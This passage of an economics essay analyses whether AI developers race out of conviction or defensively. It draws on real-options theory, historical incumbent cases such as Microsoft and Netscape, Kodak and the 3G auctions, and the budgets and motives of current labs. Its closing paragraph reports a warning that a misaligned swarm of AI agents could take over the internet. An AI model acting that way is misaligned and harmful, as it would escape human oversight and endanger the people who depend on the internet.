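Tan assumes that S is close to zero, on the grounds that the first AGI would let its owner dominate everything from research to military affairs. That is a forecast, and Tan doesn't measure it. In today's market S looks a good deal larger, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell competing models. The formula also leaves out two things that matter here. The follower pays nothing for its share, although a real one would have to build its own system. And volatility doesn't appear, because Tan compares payoffs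 only at the moment of deployment, so the formula can't show how much it is worth to wait for news. (Tan's main concern is a disaster that would hit both developers, a risk that changes the race in other ways.)

How quickly followers catch up matters too. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) showed that under some conditions an arbitrarily small head start is enough to keep rivals out, depending on whether a firm that is behind can leapfrog the leader. AI companies have done this. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, well ahead of its competitors' chatbots, but Anthropic had caught up by 2026.

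If AI systems start to do most of the research on their successors, a lead of a few months could grow instead of shrinking. How quickly followers caught up in the past may then be a poor guide to the future. A company that believes this will race even if followers have always caught up before.

The Weeds example suggests that short timelines also discourage waiting, apart from any effect of the prize's size. In that example, joint waiting breaks down at a hazard rate of 12%. If we treat the forecasts of superintelligence that Zuckerberg cited in 2025 as average waiting times, five years implies a hazard rate of 20% and seven years about 14%, both above the cutoff. The exact cutoff depends on the example's illustrative rates and on a winner taking everything, so it is not a prediction about AI.

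Weeds also mentions two complications that apply to AI and work against each other. Shortages, for example of skilled workers, give early investors an advantage, and AI companies are also short of power and land. But if firms can learn from each other's research, each has a reason to let a rival go first and then copy what works.

Finally, the value of waiting depends on whether a company can use its assets for something else. The formulas assume that it recovers nothing if the project disappoints. Suppose that the $10 billion data centre in the first example could earn $8 billion in another use when demand for AI turned out to be low. Building now would have an expected profit of $3 billion instead of $2 billion, and the advantage of waiting would shrink from $1.8 billion to $0.8 billion. So reusable assets reduce the cost of investing early, even without rivals. How much AI assets can still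 earn depends on how fast they lose value, which differs a great deal between buildings and chips. Money spent on training a model is harder to recover than money spent on buildings or chips, because the company can't turn an outdated model back into cash. Waiting should therefore be most valuable for training, where the fear of falling behind is also strongest.

Firms' behaviour so far looks more like pre-emption than joint waiting. Within about two years of ChatGPT's release, Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft had all sharply increased their spending, much as Weeds's runners all sprint once one of them breaks away. But the timing doesn't prove pre-emption, because ChatGPT was also good news about demand, which is enough to make even a patient company with no rivals invest.

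### What a pause gives back

If rivalry destroys the value of waiting, a pause that reliably holds every rival back should restore it. Suppose a project is worth 2.5 times its cost and volatility is 40%. A firm that faces a 50% hazard rate from rivals should build, because its threshold for building is 1.5 times the cost. If a pause brings the hazard rate to zero, the threshold rises to 3.7 times the cost and the firm should wait, even though it is no less optimistic about AI.

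The two-part test for defensive investment covers whether a firm would still build if its rivals reliably stopped, but not when. A firm that would still build, but later, counts as conviction-driven under the strict test because it wants the technology for its own sake. Yet it is building now only because of its rivals, and it would gain from a pause. More firms could therefore accept a slowdown than just the purely defensive investors.

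Two heads of frontier labs have said something similar. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, a questioner asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind if he would support a pause that all his competitors joined. He replied, "I think so," and Dario Amodei said, "I would prefer that." Both may have been thinking more of safety than of investment returns, but the two reasons overlap, because one thing a developer can wait to learn is whether a system is safe.

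Cooperation has a similar effect in the Weeds example. When research succeeds at a rate of 20% a year, two rivals start their first project once the patent is worth 1.5 times the cost. If they planned together, they would start the first project once the patent was worth 4.5 times the cost, and the second once it was worth about 23 times the cost. They would still do the research, but later and with less duplication.

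A pause has to cover the relevant rivals to achieve this. Suppose a firm has five rivals, each with an independent hazard rate of 10%, for a combined rate of 50%. An agreement that binds four of them removes four-fifths of that hazard but raises the threshold only from 1.5 to 2.1, about a quarter of the way back to 3.7. The firm with a project worth 2.5 times its cost would still build. This is discouraging for agreements that leave out one capable developer, for example in China, or under which one member might cheat, because most of the benefit comes from removing the last of the risk.

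The firm must also expect to learn something while it waits. If volatility is zero in the 4% example, V* equals I, so any profitable project is worth building immediately because waiting only postpones the profit. During a pause in training, companies could still do safety research and find out how much customers will pay for existing models and whether chips are getting cheaper. Tan assumes that the probability of a safe AGI after τ years of research is 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the rate of learning. If λ is 0.5, that probability is 39% after one year and 63% after two. At that rate, developers would have a lot to gain from waiting, but Tan assumes the rate and doesn't estimate it from evidence.

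Developers can't learn by waiting how capable a larger model is or what new safety problems it has, because someone has to train it first. Compared with a complete pause, pacing lets developers get some of this information, but it also makes it easier for a rival to get ahead.

The length of a pause matters for the same reason. If the firms are a year from learning what would decide the data-centre investment, they would resume the race after a six-month pause knowing little more than before. Knowing the end date, they would probably also have spent those months securing chips and power for the restart. Weeds finds that joint waiting ends in a burst of research as both firms start at once, and a pause with a fixed end date could end the same way. Firms would get more of the value of waiting from a pause that lasted until they had learned something specific, such as whether a safety method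 works, though they would have to agree beforehand on what counted as an answer.

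## How have incumbents invested when a new platform threatened them?

Earlier incumbents also faced technologies that could take away their business, and in at least one case the rival they feared collapsed. These cases offer some evidence on whether defensive spending stops when the threat ends, which nobody has yet been able to observe in AI.

### Why an incumbent might hold back

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) argued that a monopolist has less reason to innovate than a newcomer. Suppose a monopolist earns 100, and a new technology would earn its owner 130. A newcomer who invents it gains 130, but the monopolist gains only 30, because the new profit replaces the old one. If the research costs 50, the newcomer will do it and the monopolist won't. Economists call this the replacement effect.

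A newcomer can collect the full 130 only if the innovation is "drastic", meaning so good that competition from the old technology no longer limits what the newcomer can charge. Arrow found that the monopolist gains less even from smaller improvements, but he was analyzing cheaper ways to make an existing product. A new product is different because the incumbent can sell it alongside the old one. *Product Innovation Incentives* presents a model in which a monopolist that sells both gains more from the new product than a competitor would, provided the new product is better.

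Arrow also assumed that nobody else could enter the monopolist's market, with or without an invention. In the two-part test for defensive investment, this is the case in which rivals reliably don't build.

### Why an incumbent might outbid a newcomer

In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery asked what a monopolist would do if it and a newcomer could both invent the same technology. In their model, the firm that spends the most on research is certain to win the patent, as in an auction.

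Suppose the monopolist earns 100 now. If a newcomer wins the patent, the two firms will share the market and earn 40 each. The patent is therefore worth 60 to the monopolist, the difference between 100 and 40. The newcomer earns nothing without the patent, so it will bid at most 40. The monopolist can win by bidding slightly more than 40, which leaves it with almost 60 instead of the 40 it would earn if it lost.

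The monopolist has more at stake because competition shrinks the industry's total profit, here from 100 to 80. If the innovation were drastic, the newcomer would take the whole 100 and leave the monopolist with nothing, so both would value the patent at 100.

This monopolist invests purely for defense. The patent adds nothing to its profit, so it would pay nothing for the patent if no newcomer were bidding. An agreement that kept newcomers away would save it 40.

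The result depends on strong assumptions, which Gilbert later listed. One is that the patent is the only way into the market. If three different patents would each let a newcomer in, the monopolist would have to outbid 40 three times, for a total of more than 120, which exceeds what its monopoly earns. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that the argument also assumes firms can't sell patents. If they can, a newcomer that is better at research always wins the race and can then sell the patent to the monopolist, which values it more.

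Jennifer Reinganum replied in 1983 with a model in which spending more on research makes success more likely but never guarantees it. An incumbent that speeds up its research may therefore replace its own profits sooner than anyone else would have.

A simplified version of the argument uses the figures from the Arrow example. Let q be the chance that a rival will make the drastic innovation if the incumbent doesn't. Without its own research, the incumbent expects to earn 100 × (1 − q). If its research succeeds, it earns 130, a gain of 30 + 100q. Success is therefore worth 80 to the incumbent if q is 50%, and 40 if q is 10%. It is always worth 130 to a newcomer with no existing profits, so the incumbent has less reason to invest than the newcomer unless it is certain that a rival will succeed. Gilbert and Newbery's result can hold again for innovations that are not drastic. *Competition and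 Sequential Research and Development* (2025) summarises Reinganum as showing that an incumbent's incentive to forestall entry is strongest in that case.

The theories conflict less than they seem to, because they make different assumptions about rivals. If research costs 50, this incumbent invests only when q is above 20%. A slowdown that lowered q from 50% to 10% would stop the incumbent from investing but not the newcomer, whose gain of 130 doesn't depend on q.

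### Disk drives

*Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) measured these forces in the hard disk drive industry, where newcomers repeatedly displaced incumbents. As drives shrank from 14 inches across to 2.5, each new size brought in new manufacturers. A 2013 working version of the study found that only about half of incumbents ever moved to the next size, and those that did were about two years behind the newcomers.

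The study focuses on the move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives in desktop computers, using annual records of manufacturers from 1981 to 1998. Igami first used prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers would substitute one size for the other, then calculated how much a firm would earn with any given number of competitors. Finally, Igami estimated the costs of adopting the new size by finding the values that best explained when firms adopted it, entered the market or left, assuming they planned ahead and anticipated one another's moves.

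Igami then used the fitted model to remove one motive at a time. To remove cannibalisation (the loss of sales of the old product to the new one), the simulation split each incumbent into two independent firms, one for each size. To remove pre-emption, it made firms assume they couldn't influence the industry's future. The 2013 version gives the following gaps between the share of newcomers and the share of incumbents that had adopted the new size, averaged over the early years.

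| Simulation | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All motives present | 10.3 |
| No cannibalisation | 5.3 |
| No pre-emption | 16.5 |
| Newcomers and incumbents face equal adoption costs | 51.7 |

Cannibalisation accounts for about half of the gap in these figures, and for at least 57% in the published version. Without pre-emption, the gap would have been 59% wider. The desire to get ahead of rivals therefore narrowed the gap roughly as much as the desire to protect old sales widened it. Incumbents also had much lower adoption costs than newcomers, which makes it hard to attribute their delay to poor management.

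Incumbents' pre-emptive investment was concentrated in a short period. An incumbent's estimated chance of adopting the new drive size in a given year rose to 37% just before demand took off in 1988, then fell to 1%. By then about a dozen firms were making the new drives, and entering was no longer worth the cost.

Rivals keep arriving in the simulation without pre-emption, so it does not show what a pause would have done. Igami came closer by simulating a rule, announced in advance, that only the first group of firms to adopt the new size could ever make it. Through 1998, manufacturers as a group gained about $9 billion under the rule instead of losing about $10 billion, counting what they received for assets when they left the industry. They gained mainly because fewer of them paid to develop the same thing. Consumers lost $18 billion. The rule also made firms hurry, and seven of the 11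 incumbents adopted in the first year. A slowdown that protected companies already at the frontier could set off a similar rush if companies saw it coming.

### Microsoft and the internet

In May 1995 almost every personal computer ran Microsoft's Windows, so programmers wrote for Windows. In *The Internet Tidal Wave*, a memo to senior staff, Gates (1995) warned that Netscape, a young company, could change this. Its browser had 70% of users, and if programs ran inside the browser, people might not care which operating system they used. Gates told staff that they had to "match and beat their offerings" (quoted in The 1995 Blog, *'The Internet Tidal Wave,' 20 years on*, 2015).

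Microsoft was slow to respond to the internet. The Register's *How Bill Gates discovered the Web* (1998) reports that Gates claimed to have decided in April 1994 to build the internet into Windows, but that a year later a colleague was describing Microsoft's development work as chaotic. The company then moved quickly, expanding its Internet Explorer browser team from five or six people in early 1995 to more than a thousand by 1999 and spending over $100 million a year on the browser.

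Microsoft then gave the browser away. In its case against Microsoft, the U.S. Department of Justice cited the company's internal research, which showed that customers would pay $100 for an upgrade to Windows 98, but only $10 to $30 once they heard that the new browser was free. Microsoft employees had also noted that charging for the browser would hurt its market share. This pricing would make little sense if Microsoft had wanted a browser business for its own sake.

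Microsoft also looked for a way to avoid competing with Netscape. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiff's List of Trial Exhibits* includes messages about a "Netscape Discussion" from five days after the memo, and an agenda for a meeting between the companies on 21 June 1995. *Testimony Of Franklin M. Fisher*, by the government's economist, describes the approach as an attempt to divide markets. In the *Court's Findings of Fact*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia agreed that Microsoft had tried to dissuade Netscape from turning its browser into a platform. Netscape refused. Microsoft maintained that the meeting was an ordinary business discussion.

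The truce Microsoft wanted would have restrained its rival and left Windows dominant, rather than slowing both companies down. This is a reason to ask what a defensive firm means when it says it would welcome restraint.

Microsoft beat Netscape, which sold itself to the internet provider AOL in a deal announced in 1998, and by about 2002 Internet Explorer had more than 90% of users. Microsoft's behavior after that win is some of the best evidence in any of these cases. It released version 6 in August 2001, moved much of the browser team to other work, and didn't release version 7 until October 2006. Gates announced version 7 in February 2005, three months after the first full release of Firefox, a free browser descended from Netscape's that was beginning to win users.

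So Microsoft invested when a rival appeared, eased off when the rival was gone and started again when another arrived, as a defensive investor would. But it may have eased off for other reasons, because it was also fixing security flaws and struggling with a new version of Windows. The threat ended because Microsoft defeated Netscape, at a large cost in lawsuits. A defensive firm that thinks it can win may prefer defeating its rival to making an agreement.

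### Microsoft and Nokia's phones

Microsoft failed to defend its position when smartphones became the new platform. In September 2013 it agreed to buy Nokia's phone business and license its patents for €5.4 billion (about $7.2 billion). Nokia made most of the phones that ran Microsoft's phone software, which had only a few per cent of the market. Microsoft argued publicly that it couldn't risk Apple and Google shutting its software and services out of phones. It also had reason to fear that Nokia would switch to Google's Android, and Nokia released an Android phone a few months later.

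Within 15 months of completing its Nokia purchase, Microsoft wrote off $7.6 billion, more than the announced price, and cut up to 7,800 jobs. Satya Nadella, who became chief executive after the deal was signed but before it closed, later wrote that he had opposed it.

Apple and Google never eased off, so the case can't show whether Microsoft would have eased off if they had. Microsoft stopped competing in phones because it had lost. By then it was already putting its Office programs on iPhones and Android phones, which was a much cheaper way to avoid being shut out. In 2015 Microsoft and Google agreed to drop about 20 patent lawsuits against each other, but only after the contest over phones was effectively over.

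The purchase also tests the argument that missing a platform is much worse than overspending on one. In 2019 Gates called the failure to build what Android became his greatest mistake and put its cost at $400 billion. Spending $8 billion would have been a reasonable gamble if it had bought even a 2% chance of gaining that much. But the $400 billion was the value of being the main alternative to Apple, which Android already was by 2013, so Microsoft was paying for a chance at third place. Microsoft still became one of the most valuable companies in the world without a phone platform, which shows that a company can survive missing a platform even when the loss on paper is enormous.

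### The 3G auctions

In 2000 several European governments auctioned licences for third-generation (3G) mobile networks, which were expected to bring the internet to phones. An operator without a licence risked losing its customers to rivals that had one. Of all these cases, this one most resembles Gilbert and Newbery's model, because operators bid in actual auctions for a limited number of licences, and there was hardly any other way into the market.

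Britain sold five licences in April for £22.5 billion. It had reserved one for a newcomer, and the four existing operators outbid everyone else for the rest. Germany raised €50.8 billion in August. All four incumbents there won licences, as did two newcomers that never built their own networks. These results are roughly what Gilbert and Newbery would have predicted.

The end of the German auction is especially relevant to slowdowns because two firms kept competing when they could have stopped. The government was selling 12 blocks of spectrum, and each bidder could take two or three. When the seventh bidder dropped out, the remaining six could have ended the auction with two blocks each. Instead the two largest incumbents, T-Mobile and Mannesmann, kept bidding for a third block, which would have forced another company out. They eventually gave up and everyone took two blocks, but by then the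 total price had risen by roughly €20 billion, and all six firms paid more as a result.

Operators sought relief after they saw how much 3G licences cost. France had set a fixed price of €4.95 billion for each licence, and only two operators accepted it. In October 2001 it cut the price to €619 million plus 1% of 3G revenue and extended the licences from 15 to 20 years. German regulators let operators share parts of their networks. The British government gave no refunds, and the operators spent years trying to reclaim about £3.3 billion of value-added tax that they said the licence fees had included. They lost at the European Court of Justice in 2007.

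Taxpayers paid for most of this relief, and it didn't require operators to trust one another. Through network sharing, however, the companies cut their own duplicated costs by building less infrastructure separately. There is little evidence about whether they would have accepted a joint delay before the auctions. Agreements between rivals not to bid usually break competition law, so the companies had good reason not to put such an idea in writing.

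### American fibre

After Congress opened up the American telecommunications market in 1996, companies spent more than $500 billion, much of it borrowed, on networks in about five years. They laid tens of millions of miles of optical fibre. Newcomers such as Level 3, Qwest and Global Crossing built a large part of the long-distance network. They expected the internet to need everything they could build, so they look more like conviction investors than defensive ones.

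The telecoms company WorldCom made the widely repeated claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. The researchers Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko found that it was doubling about once a year. At WorldCom's rate, traffic would grow about 2,000-fold in three years, rather than eightfold. By 2002 companies were using only a few per cent of the fibre in the ground, and WorldCom and Global Crossing were bankrupt.

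AT&T, the largest long-distance company, faced falling prices and local phone companies preparing to enter its market. It spent about $100 billion on cable television companies so that it could reach homes over its own wires. In 2001 it agreed to sell the cable business for about $72 billion, including debt. AT&T had also cut costs and jobs, partly to match the margins that WorldCom reported, which turned out to be fraudulent. Because companies can react to strength that a rival doesn't have, accurate information about competitors might make a race somewhat less intense, even if nobody promises to slow down.

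Telecom spending fell by roughly half in the three years after 2000, for incumbents and newcomers alike. But lenders had stopped lending and demand had fallen short of expectations, so nobody can tell how much of AT&T's restraint was a response to its rivals cutting back. The local phone companies sought relief from rules that made them share their lines with competitors, not from the race itself. They argued that they would build more if they could keep new fibre to themselves.

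### Kodak

Kodak invested heavily in digital photography for years, although it is usually cited as an incumbent that failed to respond. One of its engineers, Steven Sasson, built the first handheld digital camera in 1975. In 1981 an internal study concluded that the company had about ten years before digital photography became a serious threat. Kodak spent billions of dollars on digital imaging research, while film remained far more profitable than digital cameras.

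Kodak used this research to develop products that kept film at the centre, and the replacement effect explains much of that choice. Its Photo CD, launched in 1992, stored scans of film photographs. In 2003, with film sales falling, the company cut its dividend by 72% to help pay for a $3 billion investment in digital products. By 2005 it sold more digital cameras in the United States than any other company, but it made little money on them. Phones then replaced most cheap cameras, and Kodak filed for bankruptcy in 2012.

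Kodak both fought and cooperated with Fuji, its main film rival. In 1995 Kodak asked the US government to act against barriers that it said kept its film out of Japanese shops. The United States took the case to the World Trade Organization and lost in 1998. Meanwhile, Kodak and Fuji had worked with Canon, Nikon and Minolta on a new film format, which they launched in 1996. Digital cameras soon made it obsolete.

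A truce between Kodak and Fuji would have achieved very little, because Sony had no film business to protect and would have carried on. In Arrow's terms, Sony stood to gain the full 130 and Kodak only 30. This case should worry anyone who hopes to slow AI through its incumbents, because their restraint doesn't bind firms that have no existing business to protect.

### Which cases people remember

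These are famous cases, and failures are more likely to become famous. Suppose 100 incumbents hold back from a new technology and ten of them collapse. If business writers describe all ten collapses and only five of the survivors, two-thirds of the published cases will be collapses, even though 90% of the companies survived. An executive who learned from those cases would greatly overestimate the risk of investing too little.

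The evidence for the general theory of disruption, in which newcomers with initially inferior products overtake established firms, has a similar weakness. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* notes that researchers have seldom tested the theory and that its original evidence came mainly from disk drives. Igami's careful estimates come from the same industry, which Igami chose partly because it was the standard example. An incumbent that responds late also doesn't always fail. *Disruptive Timing* models when an incumbent should switch to a new technology, and identifies conditions in which one that can't respond at first can still do so later. Some incumbents survive by entering other markets, as Fujifilm did when it lost the same film market as Kodak and moved into medical equipment, cosmetics and materials for screens.

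Cases in which the threat came to nothing are even harder to find. Business books rarely cover companies that were right to ignore a fashionable technology, or companies that wasted a moderate sum on one. Estimating how often defensive spending pays off would require both kinds of case.

### How AI differs

In 2023 Nadella invoked Gates's memo in connection with AI, according to Fortune's *By invoking the legendary 1995 tidal wave memo Microsoft boss Satya Nadella* (2023). But Microsoft's planned capital spending for 2026 is about 1,700 times the $100 million a year it spent on Internet Explorer, before adjusting for inflation. Internet Explorer was cheap enough that Microsoft could match Netscape without giving up anything else. Today's incumbents are using up most of their free cash flow, so an agreement that let them spend less would be worth much more to them than it would have been to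 Microsoft in the 1990s.

An incumbent also can't secure its position in AI by buying a licence, as it could in a 3G auction, because no single patent or licence controls entry and several laboratories in at least two countries can train strong models. Incumbents can buy stakes in promising newcomers, much as Salant's argument would suggest, but another newcomer can always appear. Outspending rivals therefore deters them less than it does in Gilbert and Newbery's model, and the incumbent may have to keep paying.

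Microsoft could ease off on its browser after 2001 because a good enough browser remained so for several years. AI models go out of date within months. If AI also speeds up the research on its successors, a company that eased off after winning might soon lose its lead. A defensive investor in AI would then need much stronger assurance about its rivals before easing off than Microsoft needed in 2001, when Netscape was clearly finished.

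Fear of a disaster gives even a company that expects to win the AI race a reason to slow down. Companies that expected to win in these earlier cases had no similar reason. Sony, for example, was in no danger from a better digital camera, even though digital cameras could ruin Kodak.

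## Which frontier firms invest defensively today?

None of the large AI developers invests purely for defensive reasons. Microsoft and Alphabet come closest among the big spenders, but both also have customers waiting for computing capacity. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) had no business to protect when they began, but their founders also worried about rivals. Any classification has to rely on indirect signs, such as how much revenue AI threatens, how much a company depends on income from AI, what its executives say they are building for, and whether its budget follows its rivals' budgets.

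### The budgets

Forecasts of 2026 capex rose at all four of the biggest spenders between January and July, on Fitzgerald's figures.

| | January forecast | July forecast | October forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amazon** | $200 billion | $220 billion | $220 billion |
| **Alphabet** | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $195–205 billion |
| **Microsoft** | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $175 billion | $170 billion |
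| **Meta** | $115–135 billion | $130–145 billion | $135–145 billion |

For 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase, but neither gave a figure in October. *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) mentions an expected $300 billion for Alphabet, which appears to be an outside estimate. Apple spent only about $13 billion in its 2025 financial year. The laboratories have no comparable row because so much of their computing spending appears in their partners' accounts.

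Alphabet announced its plan for 2026 a week after Meta said it would nearly double its own spending, but the timing is weak evidence that Alphabet was reacting to Meta. Companies prepare budgets months ahead, and these four all report results within a few weeks of each other. They also face the same demand and depend on the same chip suppliers, so their forecasts could rise together even if none of them were responding to the others.

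To separate the effect of rivalry on spending from that of demand, we would need to see whether rivals cut their spending when one company cuts its own for an unrelated reason. Something close to this happened in October, when Microsoft lowered its spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. The other three companies didn't lower theirs. But $5 billion is less than 1% of the four companies' total, and Microsoft still wanted the capacity, so its rivals had no reason to cut their own spending.

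### Alphabet and DeepMind

Alphabet has the most obvious business to defend. Search and related advertising brought in $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about half of its revenue (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). Growth in that business slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 17% in the second and 12% in the third. Gerut quotes a fund manager on investors' fear of "AI cannibalizing the franchise". Paid clicks on Google's ads rose 8% in the third quarter, compared with 11% over the first nine months (Rijo, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, 2026).

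Sundar Pichai thinks AI helps search. Pichai (2026), in *Q1 2026 earnings call*, said that people loved the new AI features and were "coming back to Search more", and by October he reported the fastest growth in queries for five years. He and the worried investors could both be right, because people may search more but click on fewer ads. So far the threat has only slowed the growth of Google's search revenue.

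Google's history is better evidence of defensive investment. Its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017. The company demonstrated a chatbot in 2021 but kept it from the general public. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers reportedly declared a "code red", and the company announced a public chatbot within about ten weeks. Google had worried that a chatbot would make embarrassing mistakes, and it accepted that risk only once it had a rival.

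Google DeepMind is harder to describe as a defensive investor. Its founders set out in 2010 to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. Google bought the laboratory in 2014, before OpenAI existed, and kept funding it despite losses, including about £470 million in 2018. Alphabet was therefore willing to fund ambitious AI research without a race, though at a tiny fraction of its current spending. It would probably spend more than it did in 2018 if its rivals stopped today, because nobody knew then how capable larger models would be.

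Outsiders cannot divide Alphabet's current budget between the two motives. According to Gerut, Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, told analysts in February that the same infrastructure supported DeepMind's frontier models, Google's advertising and its cloud customers. Demis Hassabis may want to build AGI whatever anyone else does, while Alphabet's board may pay for it on this scale to protect the search business.

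### Microsoft

The clearest written evidence of defensive investment comes from Microsoft. In June 2019 Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, emailed Satya Nadella and Bill Gates that he was "very, very worried" about Google's lead in AI and that Microsoft was several years behind. Nadella forwarded the email to the finance chief to explain why he wanted to act. A month later Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI.

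By 2023 Microsoft was also investing offensively. It had a small share of the search market, so it stood to gain if chatbots disrupted search. Nadella said he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google "dance". In early 2025 it slowed or paused some data-centre projects while its rivals were still expanding. A company driven only by fear of falling behind would probably not have done that. Microsoft later ran short of capacity and increased its spending again.

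Microsoft and Alphabet both reported strong cloud growth in October 2026 as demand for AI surged (Miller, 2026, *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*). If rivals stopped today, Microsoft would therefore have a good reason to keep building for its cloud customers, but less reason to train its own frontier models.

### Meta

Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, but chatbots threaten it less directly than they threaten Google, because people visit Facebook and Instagram mainly for other people's posts. Zuckerberg fears depending on a competitor's technology. In a 2024 open letter, he complained about the limits Apple had placed on Meta's phone apps and said Meta must avoid being locked into a competitor's closed AI system. If no competitor were building such a system, Meta would lose this reason to spend on AI.

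Yet Meta also presents superintelligence as a goal in itself. Meta (2026) described its new models as milestones towards "personal superintelligence for everyone", and Gerut reported that the company is moving money from its loss-making virtual reality business into AI. Zuckerberg's best-known defence of the spending mixes this motive with the defensive one. He argued that a company that had built for superintelligence in five years would be "out of position" if it arrived in three. That matters most if somebody else is ready. If nobody else were building, Meta would lose only two years of whatever superintelligence was worth to it. His public remarks don't show how much he would spend to avoid that delay.

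Demand from current customers explains less of Meta's spending than of the cloud companies' spending. Meta told investors in October that Muse, its new AI product, was very expensive to run. It expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, which would make the product profitable once its revenue had grown. But AI already helps Meta sell advertising, and Meta's revenue rose 26% in the third quarter.

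### Amazon and the case for ordinary demand

Another explanation for the spending is that these companies are building what customers have ordered. Amazon is the best example. Sales at its cloud business, AWS, rose 39.3% to $46 billion in the third quarter, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds. "Customers are gobbling it up," he told investors, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), an account of the same call, reported that AWS also had $578 billion in unfilled orders.

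Jassy doesn't seem to expect one AI company to win everything. Millward (2026) reports in *Amazon Q3 Earnings* that he expects six to eight models to become capable of at least 95% of the work customers want done over the next two or three years. Amazon can rent out computing for all of them. Fitzgerald, who counts mentions of "superintelligence" on earnings calls, found none on Amazon's or Alphabet's October calls.

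If orders explain the spending, Amazon would keep building even if Microsoft and Google stopped, because their customers would come to AWS. Amazon would then count as conviction-driven under the two-part test, although its confidence would come from its order book. It would also survive a collapse in demand for AI, since AWS made up only about 23% of its $201.9 billion in total quarterly sales (Amazon, 2026).

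But paying customers don't fully explain why the companies build so fast. A company with customers waiting could raise its prices and build at its own pace if it had no rivals to serve them first. In Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, David Cahn imagines owning the world's only AI company and knowing that AI will be as important as the internet. He thinks you would take your time, collecting some revenue and learning which cooling systems worked before committing to years of construction. Jassy similarly conceded in October that it might be "more convenient" to spread the spending over 25 years, but said this was not the world Amazon lived in.

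Cahn probably understates how fast a lone company would want to build, since it would lose income on every order it postponed.

Some of the orders also come from the race itself. OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with AWS in November 2025, and two months later Microsoft disclosed that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion of unfilled commercial orders. It is hard to say how many of those orders depend on the race, because the labs also use rented computing to serve paying customers.

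### Apple

Apple also has a lot to lose. The iPhone brings in about half of its revenue, and an AI assistant that handled most tasks could make the choice of phone matter less. Google has paid Apple around $20 billion a year to be the iPhone's default search engine, and those payments could shrink if chatbots replaced search.

Apple has responded by buying the AI it needs. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Google's AI would power Siri, Apple's assistant, Gerut reported. An incumbent can therefore face a serious threat without joining the race, as long as several suppliers compete to sell it a good model. This means Apple's restraint depends partly on other companies' spending. If one company controlled the only good model, Apple would be in the position that Zuckerberg wants to avoid.

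### The laboratories

In May 2015, several months before OpenAI was founded, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he added, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. OpenAI's founding documents, by contrast, describe a company that believes in AGI, and its 2018 charter commits it to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

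Musk later used similar reasoning to explain xAI, which SpaceX bought in early 2026. In March 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause. He launched xAI that July with the stated purpose of understanding the universe. He said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause didn't seem realistic.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In his November essay, Amodei explains that a careful developer could reduce the total risk from AI "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist". It would publish its safety methods and attract talented staff, so that other companies copied its practices. Both parts depend on Anthropic having rivals to influence. Amodei also concedes that being ahead makes the whole field move faster, so a company founded partly because of the race may be intensifying it.

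These founders were defending against what might happen if the wrong people built AGI first. Measuring how much revenue AI threatens doesn't capture this motive, because founders can have it even when their laboratory has no revenue. Among these laboratories, DeepMind, which now belongs to an incumbent, had the founding least related to rivals.

Founding stories are limited evidence of why a firm invests today. Founders look better if they entered a dangerous industry reluctantly, and companies change. OpenAI and Anthropic now earn almost all their income from AI and have investors who expect a return. If all its rivals stopped, either company would have the market to itself, so it would have a strong commercial reason to continue, whatever its founders once feared.

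### Belief in value and belief in danger

The leaders of a "conviction-driven" laboratory may believe that AI will be enormously valuable, that it could be catastrophic, or both. The label doesn't distinguish between these beliefs, which have different effects on how fast the leaders want to develop AI.

Suppose a laboratory with no rivals can finish a powerful system now or spend another year making it safer. The system is worth 1,000 if it is safe and nothing if it causes a disaster, and a year's delay reduces its value by 5%. If the extra year would cut the chance of disaster from 10% to 4%, finishing now is worth 900 on average and waiting is worth 912, so the laboratory should wait. If its leaders think the extra year would cut the chance from 1% to 0.4%, finishing now is worth 990 and waiting about 946, so it should finish now.

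Doubling the system's value doubles all four figures, so neither decision changes. In this example, whether the leaders hurry depends on how dangerous they think AI is, not on how valuable they think it is.

Almost every company here expects AI to be very valuable, so they differ more in how dangerous they think it is. In May 2023 Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and Microsoft's Kevin Scott signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Zuckerberg did not sign it, though in 2025 he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. Pichai said that year that the underlying risk was fairly high but that he was optimistic that people could deal with it. Musk has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10–20%.

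Amodei gave the most specific recent warning in September 2026, when he wrote that within 6–12 months a misaligned swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. He has also said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

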